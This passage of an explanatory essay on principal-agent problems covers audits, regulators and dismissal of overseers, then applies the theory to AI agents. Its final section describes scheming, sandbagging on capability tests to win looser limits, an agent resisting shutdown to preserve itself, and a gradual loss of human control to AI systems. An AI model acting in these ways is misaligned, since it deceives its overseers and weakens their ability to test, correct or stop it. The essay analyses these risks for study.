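These final checks test whether each aircraft matches its approved design, whereas the House committee was mainly concerned with how the design was approved. The FAA has kept more of the design approval work. When it certified the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, in August 2026, it said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot alerts and other safety-critical features. Boeing's inspectors still have two principals, but the FAA does more of the checking itself where a mistake could affect every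 aircraft of that type.

### One president in charge

Until 2026 the law also protected the heads of many American regulators from being dismissed at will by the president, their most powerful potential principal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five seats, and members of one party can hold no more than three. A president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

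Slaughter sued, but the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), holding six to three that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will because they exercise executive power on his behalf. The three dissenters expect the ruling to apply to dozens of other commissions, including those that regulate nuclear power and dangerous consumer products.

Chief Justice Roberts argued for the majority that a single president makes government more accountable because voters know whom to blame "and whom to fire" when power is exercised badly. He also thought that independence from the president often meant more obedience to Congress. Clinton and colleagues' survey supports him on this point. Executives at independent commissions rated Congress's relative influence 0.78 points higher than executives at otherwise similar agencies did, a difference equal to about three and a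 half steps in the number of committees. Weingast and Moran likewise described the FTC of the 1970s as following a Senate subcommittee.

The ruling probably changes little for a commissioner who takes bribes, because presidents could already dismiss commissioners for malfeasance. Presidents no longer have to prove it, which may help in some cases. The ruling matters more for commissioners who disagree with the president, and whether it reduces or increases abuse there depends on what the disagreement is about. A president can now remove a commissioner who is protecting an industry at the public's expense, or one who refuses to protect the president's friends.

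Justice Sotomayor's dissent concentrated on this danger, arguing that limits on dismissal kept agencies from being used to punish political enemies or grant favours to allies. Without those limits, a president can get around the requirement for members of both parties by dismissing everyone from the other party. A company that wanted an improper favour from the old FTC needed three of its five votes. If the president can remove anyone who refuses, the company may need to win over only the president. But journalists watch a president far more closely than they watch a trade commissioner, so the favour might be more likely to come out.

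Sotomayor also pointed out that presidents already had considerable influence over the FTC. They chose its chair and shaped its budget, and its priorities changed from one administration to the next. That influence weakens the majority's claim that voters had nobody to hold responsible, but suggests the ruling may change less in practice than the dissent feared.

Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but shared some of the dissenters' worries. He wrote that a company that displeases the White House might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, but then face a hostile FTC rule and a prosecution for a new offence that the financial regulator had created. He wanted the courts to stop Congress from giving agencies so much power to make rules and judge disputes. Congress may have needed only a simple majority to grant that power, but taking it back will be hard because the president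 can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

Voters are also a less precise check than the majority's argument implies. Each has one vote to judge a president's handling of wars, taxes and every regulator, so few will base it on how the FTC treated a merger. A second-term president can't run again, so the majority's argument then depends on the president's party having enough to lose to discipline its leader, as in Ferejohn's model.

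The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it held that the president's power to remove the bank's governors remained restricted, partly because of a long tradition of independent monetary policy, as HR Dive reports. An economic argument also supports the exception, because a president who could dismiss the governors would struggle to convince people that inflation would stay low.

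### What number does by itself

Principals are more likely to disagree as their number grows, so it is hard to separate the effect of number from the effect of disagreement. Suppose each committee is equally likely to want an agency to move left or right, independently of the others. Two committees will agree half the time. The chance that all agree falls to one in eight with four committees and about one in a thousand with eleven. At the 30 agencies where Clinton and colleagues could compare the committees' views, executives named an average of eleven committees. Real committees agree more often than this calculation assumes, but 25 of the 30 agencies still had at least one committee to their left and one to their right.

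Clinton and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the number of committees from the effect of disagreement among them. Among these agencies, having more committees was still associated with weaker congressional influence, while disagreement made no detectable difference. They call this result speculative, because there were only 30 agencies and nearly all had both many committees and much disagreement. If it holds up, it favours Gailmard's explanation, in which even committees that agree leave the work to one another. But Napolio's agencies seem to have valued disagreement among their overseers, so vetoes probably matter too.

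The most direct evidence on abuse comes from public purchasing, and it is mixed. Favouritism added less to the cost of Czech contracts when a higher level of government also supervised the purchase. In Pakistani Punjab, prices fell when the government took some authority away from accountants who could hold up payments. An overseer who can only inspect and report has less opportunity to demand a bribe than one whose approval is required, so a government can have its officials checked without adding another approval that citizens might have to pay a bribe to get.

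Even in these cases, the overseers' powers changed along with their number. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign one or two auditors to each town, give every auditor the same instructions and powers, and measure how much money went missing. If the towns with two auditors lost more, conflicting aims and vetoes could not explain it, and the most likely reason would be that each auditor had relied on the other.

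## Does closing the information gap reduce abuse?

A second auditor reduces abuse only if somebody acts on the findings. A mayor who expects voters and judges to do nothing can ignore even a damning report.

### Telling villages that auditors are coming

Olken's engineers dug into the Indonesian roads as part of an experiment on audits, described in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007). The experiment covered 608 villages in Java that were each about to build a road. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. Auditors normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. After the government awarded the money but before building began, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of villages that auditors would certainly come.

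In the villages that expected an audit, 19.2 percent of the road's reported cost was missing, compared with 27.7 percent in the other villages. The estimated difference is 8.5 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 17 points. A broader measure that included culverts and retaining walls gave a similar and somewhat more certain result. Theft fell no further in villages that auditors visited during construction as well as afterwards, so the reduction seems to have come from the expectation of an audit rather than from anything the auditors corrected on site.

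Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain of an audit. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90 percent of these villages, but most of the problems were lapses in procedure. A missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement, for example, is suspicious but doesn't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare.

The mayor from earlier sections, for example, steals if his chance of punishment is below 25 percent. Suppose auditors find proof of theft on 40 percent of their visits, and 40 percent of those cases lead to punishment. If auditors visit 4 percent of towns, his chance of punishment is 0.6 percent. If they visit every town, it rises to 16 percent, and he still gains by stealing.

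The Indonesian auditors also read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, so the experiment combined monitoring with publicity. Audits had the largest effect where the village head would face re-election within two years, and Olken's estimates imply that missing spending there fell to about 6 percent. He didn't choose which villages had elections coming, so they may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that monitoring works better when voters will soon have a chance to punish the official.

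Some officials may have switched to a kind of favouritism that the auditors weren't checking. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in others, a large difference when only 30 percent of households had such work. It seems less likely that officials hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, since audits did not have the same effect on hiring of people with many social ties, whom officials might also have trusted, and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid jobs.

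### Asking the villagers to watch

Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the projects themselves. In some villages, his staff arranged for 300 or 500 invitations to be sent out for the meetings where project leaders explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

The invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, which made up more than two-thirds of the cost. Workers who don't get their wages lose their own money, and the invitations may have brought more of them to the meetings. A thinner road harms every villager a little, so each can leave the complaint to someone else.

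Other villages also received anonymous comment forms, and staff read out a summary at each meeting. The forms revealed no more corruption than the invitations alone, but they raised the share of meetings that took serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, from about 2 percent to nearly 4. Olken suggests that villagers were more willing to support a complaint once they knew others agreed with it. The forms reduced theft only when schools distributed them, because village officials tended to give them to their own supporters.

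Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data and found that the villagers had been effective where no special audit was coming:

| | Usual 4% chance of an audit | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| No extra invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations sent through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

*Average share of spending that was missing. Some of the invitations came with comment forms.*

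Inviting the villagers reduced missing spending by about as much as an audit did, but doing both was no better than the audit alone. People in audited villages were also less likely to attend meetings or report problems, perhaps because they expected the auditors to deal with them. Gailmard's model predicts this kind of free-riding among congressional committees.

Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that villagers' monitoring was almost three times as cost-effective as auditing. A government should be cautious about replacing its auditors on this evidence, because the pattern appeared only after researchers divided the villages into small groups, and invitations that neighbourhood heads distributed had little effect.

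### After the auditors leave

Brazil's federal government has audited towns by public lottery since 2003. In May 2009 it told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. As in Indonesia, the prospect of an audit was enough to change behaviour. Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig found that the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent.

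To test whether the effect lasts, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared towns picked by the lottery for the first time with towns it had also picked before. Both groups had faced the same chance of selection, but corruption was about 8 percent lower in the towns with an earlier audit. The auditors found no fewer cases of mismanagement there, which suggests that the earlier audits had made officials more honest but no more competent.

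Mayors in Brazil had to guess how likely an audit was, because the chance during a four-year term ranged from 8.6 to 26.4 percent depending on the state, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*. A past audit could therefore affect their behaviour by changing their estimate of the risk. Mayors seem to have learned from their neighbours' audits as well as their own. Each additional audit in a neighbouring town reduced corruption by 7.5 percent where there was local radio, but had no detectable effect where there was no local media.

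The savings were worthwhile, though most of the corruption continued. An average town received 15 million reais a year from the federal government, of which about 30 percent, or 4.5 million, was lost to corruption. Cutting that loss by 8 percent saves 360,000 reais. Avis and colleagues estimate the saving at about 567,000 when they include the effect on neighbouring towns.

They then used a model to estimate why corruption had fallen. Audits might help voters remove dishonest mayors, attract better candidates, or make mayors more afraid of losing an election or being prosecuted. Second-term mayors help separate these explanations because they can't run again but can still go to prison. In the model, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72 percent of the fall. These consequences include damage to a mayor's reputation, however, so fear of the courts alone may explain less.

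An earlier audit raised the likelihood of legal action, such as a police operation or a conviction, by about 20 percent. That is an increase of about half a percentage point from a base of 3 percent, according to J-PAL's summary. The effect came mostly from towns where a court was based. Audits deter mayors less when there is no judge nearby to try the crimes they reveal.

### Auditors who depend on the people they audit

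The Indonesian and Brazilian auditors worked for the central government and seem to have reported honestly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, by contrast, factories hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Like the inspectors on Boeing's payroll, these auditors had two principals, a regulator that wanted the truth and a company that often didn't want it reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories typically paid less for an audit than the auditor would have had to spend on proper measurements, so some auditors probably weren't taking them. Auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the study found that 59 percent were.

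The rules already allowed the regulator to ban auditors for false reports, but few people checked. In the experiment, covering 473 plants, the researchers and the regulator changed several things at once for a randomly chosen half. They assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a flat fee from a central fund. The fee was high enough to cover the work. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

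An example shows why this might work. Suppose an auditor has fifteen clients who each pay $500 a year, and an honest report about a dirty plant would lose one of them, so lying saves $500. If there is a 20 percent chance that somebody repeats the reading, and being caught would lose the auditor all fifteen clients, lying has an expected cost of $1,500. Assigning auditors to plants also removes the original incentive to lie, because a plant can't dismiss its auditor for telling the truth.

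False reports that a plant met the pollution standard fell by 80 percent. The same auditors reported more truthfully at plants under the reformed audit system than at their other clients, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

Honest audits achieved more than the regulator's extra inspections, perhaps because they covered every plant in the reformed group, including dirty ones the inspectors might have missed. The regulator also reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants risked the most from an accurate report.

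Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package, so they can't say which part mattered most. Higher pay alone would probably not have been enough, because an official who never expects to be caught can keep both the high salary and the bribe. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky studied a crackdown on corruption in Buenos Aires's public hospitals and found that better-paid purchasing officials were more honest only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

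### Audits that discourage auctions

Audits can also change the behaviour of officials who have done nothing wrong. Chile's government wanted its agencies to buy more through public auctions and less through direct contracts with suppliers they chose themselves. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) found in *Distortion by Audit* that audits led agencies to use fewer auctions and more direct contracts.

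Chile's national auditor scored agencies by importance and audited more of those above certain cutoffs. Agencies just above a cutoff were similar to those just below it, but were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. The share of their budgets they spent through auctions was 7 to 9 points lower, and the share they spent through direct contracts was 6 to 8 points higher. They justified more than half of this shift as a response to an "emergency", an excuse that officials were known to overuse. Small, local and existing suppliers won more of the work, and there were signs that prices rose.

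The cause seems to have been the auditors' checklist, which had 53 possible checks, most of them aimed at auctions and only four to seven at direct contracts. If each check had a 2 percent chance of turning up a mistake, an honest official who ran an auction and faced all 53 would have a 66 percent chance of at least one adverse finding, compared with 10 percent for one who signed a direct contract and faced five. In practice auditors didn't use the whole list, but on the 105 contracts for which they recorded their work, they ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts and reported twice as many findings.

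Few of these findings led to formal penalties, yet 73 percent of purchasing officials thought the overall consequences would be at least as bad as losing 5 percent of a year's income. Many worried about their careers or what colleagues would think. Fear of embarrassment can deter corruption, but here it also discouraged officials from using the more open procedure.

Gerardino and colleagues suggest that auditors could check the same number of steps in each kind of purchase, look harder at the reasons for avoiding an auction, or visit agencies that use direct contracts unusually often. Some of these changes would lead auditors to find fewer mistakes, so auditors who are judged by how many they find might resist them.

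### Publishing the results before an election

The random timing of Brazil's audits also let Ferraz and Finan test whether publicity makes corrupt mayors more likely to lose office. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* covers 373 towns whose mayors could run again in October 2004. The government published its findings on 205 of the towns before the election and on the other 168 afterwards. Those 168 towns show how mayors with similar records did when voters hadn't seen the reports.

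Publishing an audit report before the election lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 3.6 percentage points on average, but this effect was not statistically significant. The average combines cases where auditors found corruption with cases where they found none. Among mayors whose reports came out after the election, about 40 percent were re-elected, almost regardless of what the auditors later found. When reports came out before the election, 53 percent of mayors were re-elected if auditors had found no corruption, but only about 20 percent were if auditors had found three violations, such as rigged bidding or inflated invoices.

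Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate is that each additional violation in a published report cut the chance of re-election by 7 percentage points. It excludes eleven towns with more than five violations and is significant only at the 10 percent level. With all the towns included, the estimate falls to 3.8 points and could easily be due to chance. A curve fits the full data better than a straight line and implies a loss of almost 18 points at three violations. Voters probably punished serious corruption, but the size of the punishment is uncertain.

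Local radio seems to have made a large difference. In towns with a station, a report of three violations reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points, compared with 3.7 points in towns without one, according to J-PAL's *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*. A clean report in a town with radio raised the mayor's chance by 17 points. The stations were not randomly assigned, but the pattern remained when Ferraz and Finan controlled for differences in education, town size and political competition.

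A model in an early draft by Ferraz and Finan (2006) helps explain both results. In the model, only voters who hear the news respond, and they respond to the difference between what they learn and what they already believed. Suppose voters expect one violation. A report of one violation then changes no votes. If the report lists three, and each unexpected violation turns 5 percent of those who hear about it against the mayor, he loses 10 percent of them. If 80 percent of voters hear the news, 8 percent of all voters switch to his opponent and his margin falls by 16 points, enough to overturn the average margin of about 14 points in the previous election. If only 20 percent hear it, his margin falls by 4 points and he probably still wins.

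Opposition candidates helped spread the audit reports. In the small town of Viçosa, a challenger publicised the mayor's bad audit with pamphlets and a large television screen in the town centre, and won by 200 votes. Unlike most voters, a challenger has a strong reason to read a dull document about public spending.

### Mayors who have another election to face

Voters may also prevent corruption before any report exists, because mayors want to be re-elected. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) found that, as the re-election model predicts, mayors who could run again misappropriated less than those who couldn't, by 27 percent.

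Second-term mayors differ in other ways too. They have had more time to learn how to steal, for example, but they have also won twice and may be more capable. Simply comparing them with first-term mayors could therefore exaggerate or understate the effect of the term limit.

The difference was larger in towns where people had less access to information and courts were less likely to punish corruption. This is surprising, because re-election should matter less to a mayor whose voters know little. One possible reason is that active courts and journalists give second-term mayors something to fear too, so they behave more like first-term mayors. Where courts and journalists do little, the next election may be the only restraint, and it disappears in the second term.

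Puerto Rico's experience suggests that elections can also reduce corruption temporarily. Gustavo Bobonis, Luis Cámara Fuertes and Rainer Schwabe studied the island's regular municipal audits. Corruption was considerably lower in towns whose audit reports came out shortly before an election than in those whose reports came out afterwards. By the next round of audits the difference had disappeared, although voters had re-elected more of the mayors whose reports came out before the election. Voters seem to have chosen mayors who were good at responding to an audit rather than ones who were honest without it.

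Avis and colleagues point out that mayors could anticipate their audits in Puerto Rico but not in Brazil, where audits were assigned by lottery. An unpredictable audit gives a mayor a reason to behave throughout the term. But under a lottery, reports will often come out just after an election, and voters then have to wait years to act on them. Auditing at random and withholding each report until shortly before the next election would solve this, but it would leave some corrupt mayors in office for longer.

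### Why publicity often fails

The best-known success story about publicity comes from Uganda. In the mid-1990s, local officials took most of the money the government sent to primary schools. From 1997, newspapers published how much each district received and when. Reinikka and Svensson (2004), in *The Power of Information*, reported that the share diverted fell from 80 percent in 1995 to less than 20 percent in 2001.

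Newspapers may deserve only part of the credit. In later work, Reinikka and Svensson compared schools with and without access to newspapers and found that access increased the share of their entitlement that schools received by 13 percent. That difference is much smaller than the overall improvement, so most of the improvement happened in both groups. Some of it could still be due to the campaign, since an official who knows that the figures are public may stop stealing even from schools without newspapers. But Uganda also introduced free primary education in 1997 and was reforming its public finances. Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, accepts that information played a critical role but argues that publishing the grants can't explain the whole improvement.

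More rigorous tests of publicity have been less encouraging. EGAP, a network of political scientists, coordinated the Metaketa trials, in which separate teams gave voters information about their politicians shortly before an election. The teams agreed in advance how to combine their results, and completed six trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. In 2019 Thad Dunning and colleagues reported that, on average, neither good nor bad news had a detectable effect on votes for the incumbent.

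One difference is who received the information. Ugandan head teachers could see from the newspaper that a grant had been paid, and they knew that their own school was still waiting for it. Indonesian workers knew whether they had received their wages. These people had a personal loss to recover, whereas a voter who receives a leaflet about municipal accounts has little to gain by studying it. Voters in the Metaketa trials also often received the information privately and couldn't be sure that others had seen it. Radio listeners in Brazil knew that their neighbours could hear the same report. Olken's comment forms may have worked similarly, by showing villagers that they weren't alone.

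Information about abuse also has to be worse than voters expected if it is to reduce support for the governing party. In the Mexican trial, Eric Arias and colleagues gave voters leaflets about how much money their local government had misspent. The governing party gained votes on average, because many people had expected worse. That may be a reasonable response if voters think the alternative would misspend more.

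Information about even serious wrongdoing is of little use to people who can't do much about it. Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo told voters in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco when auditors had rejected their mayor's accounts. In a survey, people said they would punish a hypothetical mayor with such a record, but the information had no detectable effect on how they voted in the real election. The researchers suggest that jobs, health services and loyalty to local political families mattered more to voters. With only one vote, a person may have to choose between an honest candidate and one who will improve local services.

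In another Mexican experiment, Alberto Chong and colleagues found in 2015 that leaflets about severe corruption reduced turnout and votes for both incumbents and challengers. Persson, Rothstein and Teorell would expect something close to this in a very corrupt country, where people may take proof against one politician as a sign that all of them are dishonest. Courts are less affected by this problem, because a judge can convict a mayor without finding a better replacement. That may be why fear of prosecution seems to have reduced corruption in Brazil more than fear of voters did.

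Ferraz and Finan's result and the Metaketa average may be closer than they look. Ferraz and Finan's average effect was also indistinguishable from zero, and the punishment they found depended on serious violations and local radio. A leaflet campaign that mixes mild and severe news and reaches people one at a time would probably miss most of such an effect.

### When the president dismisses the auditors

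American inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and misconduct from inside the departments they oversee. They report both to the head of the department and to Congress, and the president can dismiss those he appoints. In 2022 Congress tightened the rules on dismissal, so that the president had to give it 30 days' notice and detailed reasons specific to each case.

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general without that notice, in emails that cited changing priorities. In February he also dismissed the inspector general of USAID, the foreign aid agency, a day after the inspector's office warned that staff cuts were making it hard to oversee $8.2 billion of unspent aid. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove his motive.

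Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them because he could give Congress the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice rule therefore gives Congress information and time to object but no power to stop the dismissal, so inspectors have little added protection if Congress does nothing.

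A president may have an honest reason to replace an inspector who is ineffective or biased. But other inspectors may also learn from the removal what kind of report could get them fired. Like the town engineer whose mayor could dismiss her, they might avoid investigations that would embarrass the White House, while still catching contractors who overcharge for supplies.

Such an effect is hard to measure. Most of the auditors and investigators are career staff who can keep working under a temporary head, so an office may publish as many reports as before. A fall in reports could mean either less waste or less effort to find it. A better test would compare investigations of the president's priorities with routine ones, before and after the dismissals. If the politically sensitive investigations became rarer or slower and the routine ones did not, that would be evidence of intimidation.

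Stronger protection for inspectors general against dismissal may be hard to defend in court after *Trump v. Slaughter*, since they also work in the executive branch. Congress could instead rely more on the Government Accountability Office, its own auditor, whose head the president can't dismiss. But that office depends on departments to hand over their records, and an inspector inside a department is more likely to know which ones to ask for.

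## Does the theory apply when the agent is an AI system?

The agents discussed so far are people, who can lose a salary, a career or their liberty. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages, has none of these to lose, but it may still have information that the person instructing it lacks. Researchers have debated since 2019 whether a theory developed for managers and officials is useful for understanding AI agents.

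### The dispute over cleverer agents

That year the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how people might gradually lose control of powerful AI systems. Companies and governments would use them to pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints about the police, and these measures would match what people care about less and less. Systems that happened to seek influence would also tend to gain it, until people could no longer regain control.

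The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on agency gives little reason to expect this. He thinks an agent's rents and the principal's losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work. Suppose one adviser earns a client $100,000 a year but loses $10,000 of it through self-serving choices, while a much better adviser earns $1 million and loses $100,000. The client keeps $900,000 with the better adviser instead of $90,000, and would be worse off only if that adviser lost more than $910,000.

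Economists have found many things that make agents harder to control, including hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination among agents. Hanson points out that intelligence isn't one of them. Most models already assume a perfectly rational agent, and the losses in them are still modest. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better by choosing stupid ministers.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, took up the example in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*. Richard III was the official protector of the young Edward V of England and deposed him. In China, the regent Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor under house arrest. The ten-year-old Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study agents whom strong institutions will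 punish for gross betrayal. In the condition G > pF, the expected punishment, pF, is large in business and was often small at court.

Readers objected that Armstrong had chosen only cases that ended badly. To show that a gap in wisdom is dangerous, he would need to compare how often ministers deposed child rulers with how often they deposed adult ones. Armstrong answered that he had mentioned child rulers mainly because Hanson did, and that he used depositions as an example of an agency problem economists rarely list. His examples are also better evidence about power than about intelligence, since a regent with an army can depose a ruler without being clever.

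Another reader thought Hanson was answering the wrong question, because a single failure could be catastrophic even if the average outcome is good. If each of 1,000 independent AI agents has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 percent. But copies of the same model aren't independent, so they might all behave well or all fail together.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic literature on the principal-agent problem in 2020 and found that it settled little about AI systems. Paul Christiano told them that ordinary rents would be enough for his scenario, in which AI systems accumulate rents and later use the resulting influence against people. Economic models measure how much an agent gains, but not what it does with the gains.

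Carlier and Davidson concluded that AI agents could earn some rents. They first called this inevitable, but a reader pointed out that a principal who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer may leave the agent with no rent, even when the principal can't observe the agent's actions. Competition might also keep rents low, because copying an AI system is much easier than training another human expert. More complex tasks would tend to raise rents.

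The literature is least helpful about extreme cases. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and the machine finds a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Almost every economic model rules out this kind of surprise by assuming that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

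Most models also assume that courts will enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson thought people would stop using AI agents they couldn't hold to an agreement. That seems too hopeful, because a company could come to depend on an agent before discovering the problem. Hanson answered that critics can complain about unproven assumptions in any field. This is true, but these assumptions rule out the failures the two sides disagree about.

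### What carries over from human agents

The theory's account of hidden information applies well to AI systems. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider AI agents that delegate to other AI agents. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to review 10,000 pages of contracts. The agent gives 500 pages to each of twenty others, and each returns a one-page summary. The supervising agent can't tell from those 20 pages what the summaries left out. It could check by reading all the contracts itself, but then delegating would have saved it no work.

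Technical progress might narrow the information gap, but Rauba and colleagues doubt that it will close. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Nobody can reliably read a model's aims from the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and the reasoning it writes out may not be how it reached its answer. A human supervisor can also take longer to check the work than to do it.

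The same approach has been applied to scheming, in which an AI system deliberately withholds or distorts information to advance an aim that its principal doesn't share. Scheming that does harm now is hidden action, whereas an AI system that behaves well until people trust it with more power is hiding what kind of agent it is. Better monitoring helps with hidden action, but hidden aims call for better tests before anyone hands over power.

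The theory applies only loosely to an AI system, because the system doesn't sign a contract. Rauba and colleagues suggest treating the public release of a model as the moment of contracting. Their argument that scheming can be rational also assumes that the system has a conflicting aim and pursues it fairly consistently. They defend this assumption by saying that developers train these systems to optimise objectives, but such training doesn't guarantee that the finished system will pursue any single aim.

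Pay, dismissal and reputation apply less well to AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which methods are off limits. The law imposes a duty of loyalty on human agents, so the principal needn't list every prohibition. Kolt sees getting an AI agent to observe that duty reliably as much the same problem as aligning it with human aims.

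A bonus gives an AI agent no reason to try harder unless somebody has designed it to want money. But an agent that wanted money for itself would have the conflict of interest that agency law is supposed to control. Dismissal has a similar drawback, because an agent that valued its own survival would have a reason to resist being switched off. Switching it off may also be expensive if a business depends on it.

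Kolt adds that when AI agents fail, the cause is often incompetence. A customer service agent that invents a refund policy gains nothing by it. Such a failure is closer to passive waste than to bribery, and a threat of punishment wouldn't fix it.

Penalties can still influence the company behind the agent. If releasing an unreliable agent saves a company $2 million but carries a 10 percent chance of $30 million in damages and lost customers, the company has good reason to fix the agent before release. Kolt therefore wants clearer liability and better ways for outsiders to see what AI agents are doing. The company can also retrain the agent, a more direct remedy than any employer has with an employee.

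Human supervisors may be unable to keep up with AI agents that work much faster than people do. Developers can use other AI systems as monitors, but these may have the same faults as the agents they monitor. AI agents can also create other agents in moments. The common law generally lets an agent appoint a subagent only in an emergency or if the agent reasonably believes the principal consents.

### Aligned with whom?

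LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI system can be aligned only to a degree and only with a particular principal, and that the same system can serve one principal well and another badly.

One of his examples is software that predicts where crime will occur. Police want less crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where officers have patrolled. It therefore sends more officers to areas already heavily policed, and they make more arrests there. The result might satisfy a police department but not the residents, who know least about how the software works.

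LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as AI systems do more kinds of work, spread to more settings and affect more varied groups of people. He contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and has a narrow, measurable aim that few people dispute.

Disagreement among principals probably matters more here than their number. A million people who all want accurate translations may be easier to serve than two parents who consult the same AI system about custody of their child. LaCroix also counts everyone a system affects as a possible principal. In the usual sense, residents who never instructed the police software aren't its principals, though they are among the principals of the police. Kolt raises a related worry that an agent can serve its user too faithfully, since one that is perfectly loyal to a fraudster will help commit fraud.

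### Hiding a capability is easier than faking one

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, ask how to manage an AI agent when its aims and abilities are both unknown. They don't need to assume it has feelings or desires, because its "preferences" can be read as just a compact description of the choices it consistently makes.

The model depends on a difference between two kinds of deception, hiding an ability and faking one. An AI system that can find security flaws in software may deliberately fail a test of that skill, which researchers call sandbagging, but a system that lacks the skill can't pass.

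In the model, a designer announces what each test result will allow the AI system to do. The system takes the test and receives its permissions, then learns what the situation requires and acts. The designer has to prevent a capable system from pretending to be weak and then misusing the freedom that weak systems receive. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer need only consider rules under which the system does best by showing its true ability and following instructions, because no other rules can achieve more.

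The paper's sandbagging example uses the same mathematics as the flood barrier example. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay for repairs whose right cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000. The agent knows the right cost but tends to overspend by a fixed amount. The company can set a spending limit, and its loss is the square of the difference between what the agent spends and the right cost. As before, the best limit is either $100,000 minus the overspend or the cost of the largest job the agent can handle, whichever is lower.

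The agent is equally likely to be a weaker model, which can handle jobs of up to $80,000, or a stronger one, which can handle all the jobs. The company doesn't know which it has, but it can run a test.

| | Overspending (weaker / stronger) | Best limits if the company knows the model | Best limits if the stronger model can sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model overspends more | $5,000 / $35,000 | $80,000 / $65,000 | $75,000 / $75,000 |
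| Stronger model overspends less | $35,000 / $5,000 | $65,000 / $95,000 | $65,000 / $95,000 |

If the stronger model overspends more, the company would like to give it the tighter limit. But the stronger model could then fail the test and spend up to $80,000. The company does better to set one limit for both:

100 − √((5² + 35²)/2) = 75

in thousands of dollars. The test is now useless, because the limit is the same whatever the score. The company's expected loss is about 8 percent higher than if it knew which model it had.

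If the stronger model overspends less, it gets the looser limit and gains nothing by hiding its ability. The weaker model would also benefit from that limit but can't pass the test. The company therefore does as well as if it had known from the start which model it had, and its expected loss is about 9 percent lower than under the best single limit. If models could fake abilities as easily as they can hide them, the weaker model would claim the looser limit too, and this gain would disappear.

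These results bear on the safety policies of the leading AI companies, which generally require stricter safeguards for more capable models. If a low score on capability tests brings more freedom, a model has a reason to sandbag, or score low on purpose. The company can remove that reason by never loosening the limits when the score falls, but it then restricts some weak models more than it otherwise would. Researchers are also trying to make sandbagging harder, for instance by adding random noise to a model to expose hidden abilities.

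In the example, the company knows whether stronger models are more or less biased, but nobody can yet say this with confidence. Bergemann and colleagues also consider the case where models of average ability are the most biased. The company should then give many models the same limit and allow more freedom only to those that pass the hardest tests.

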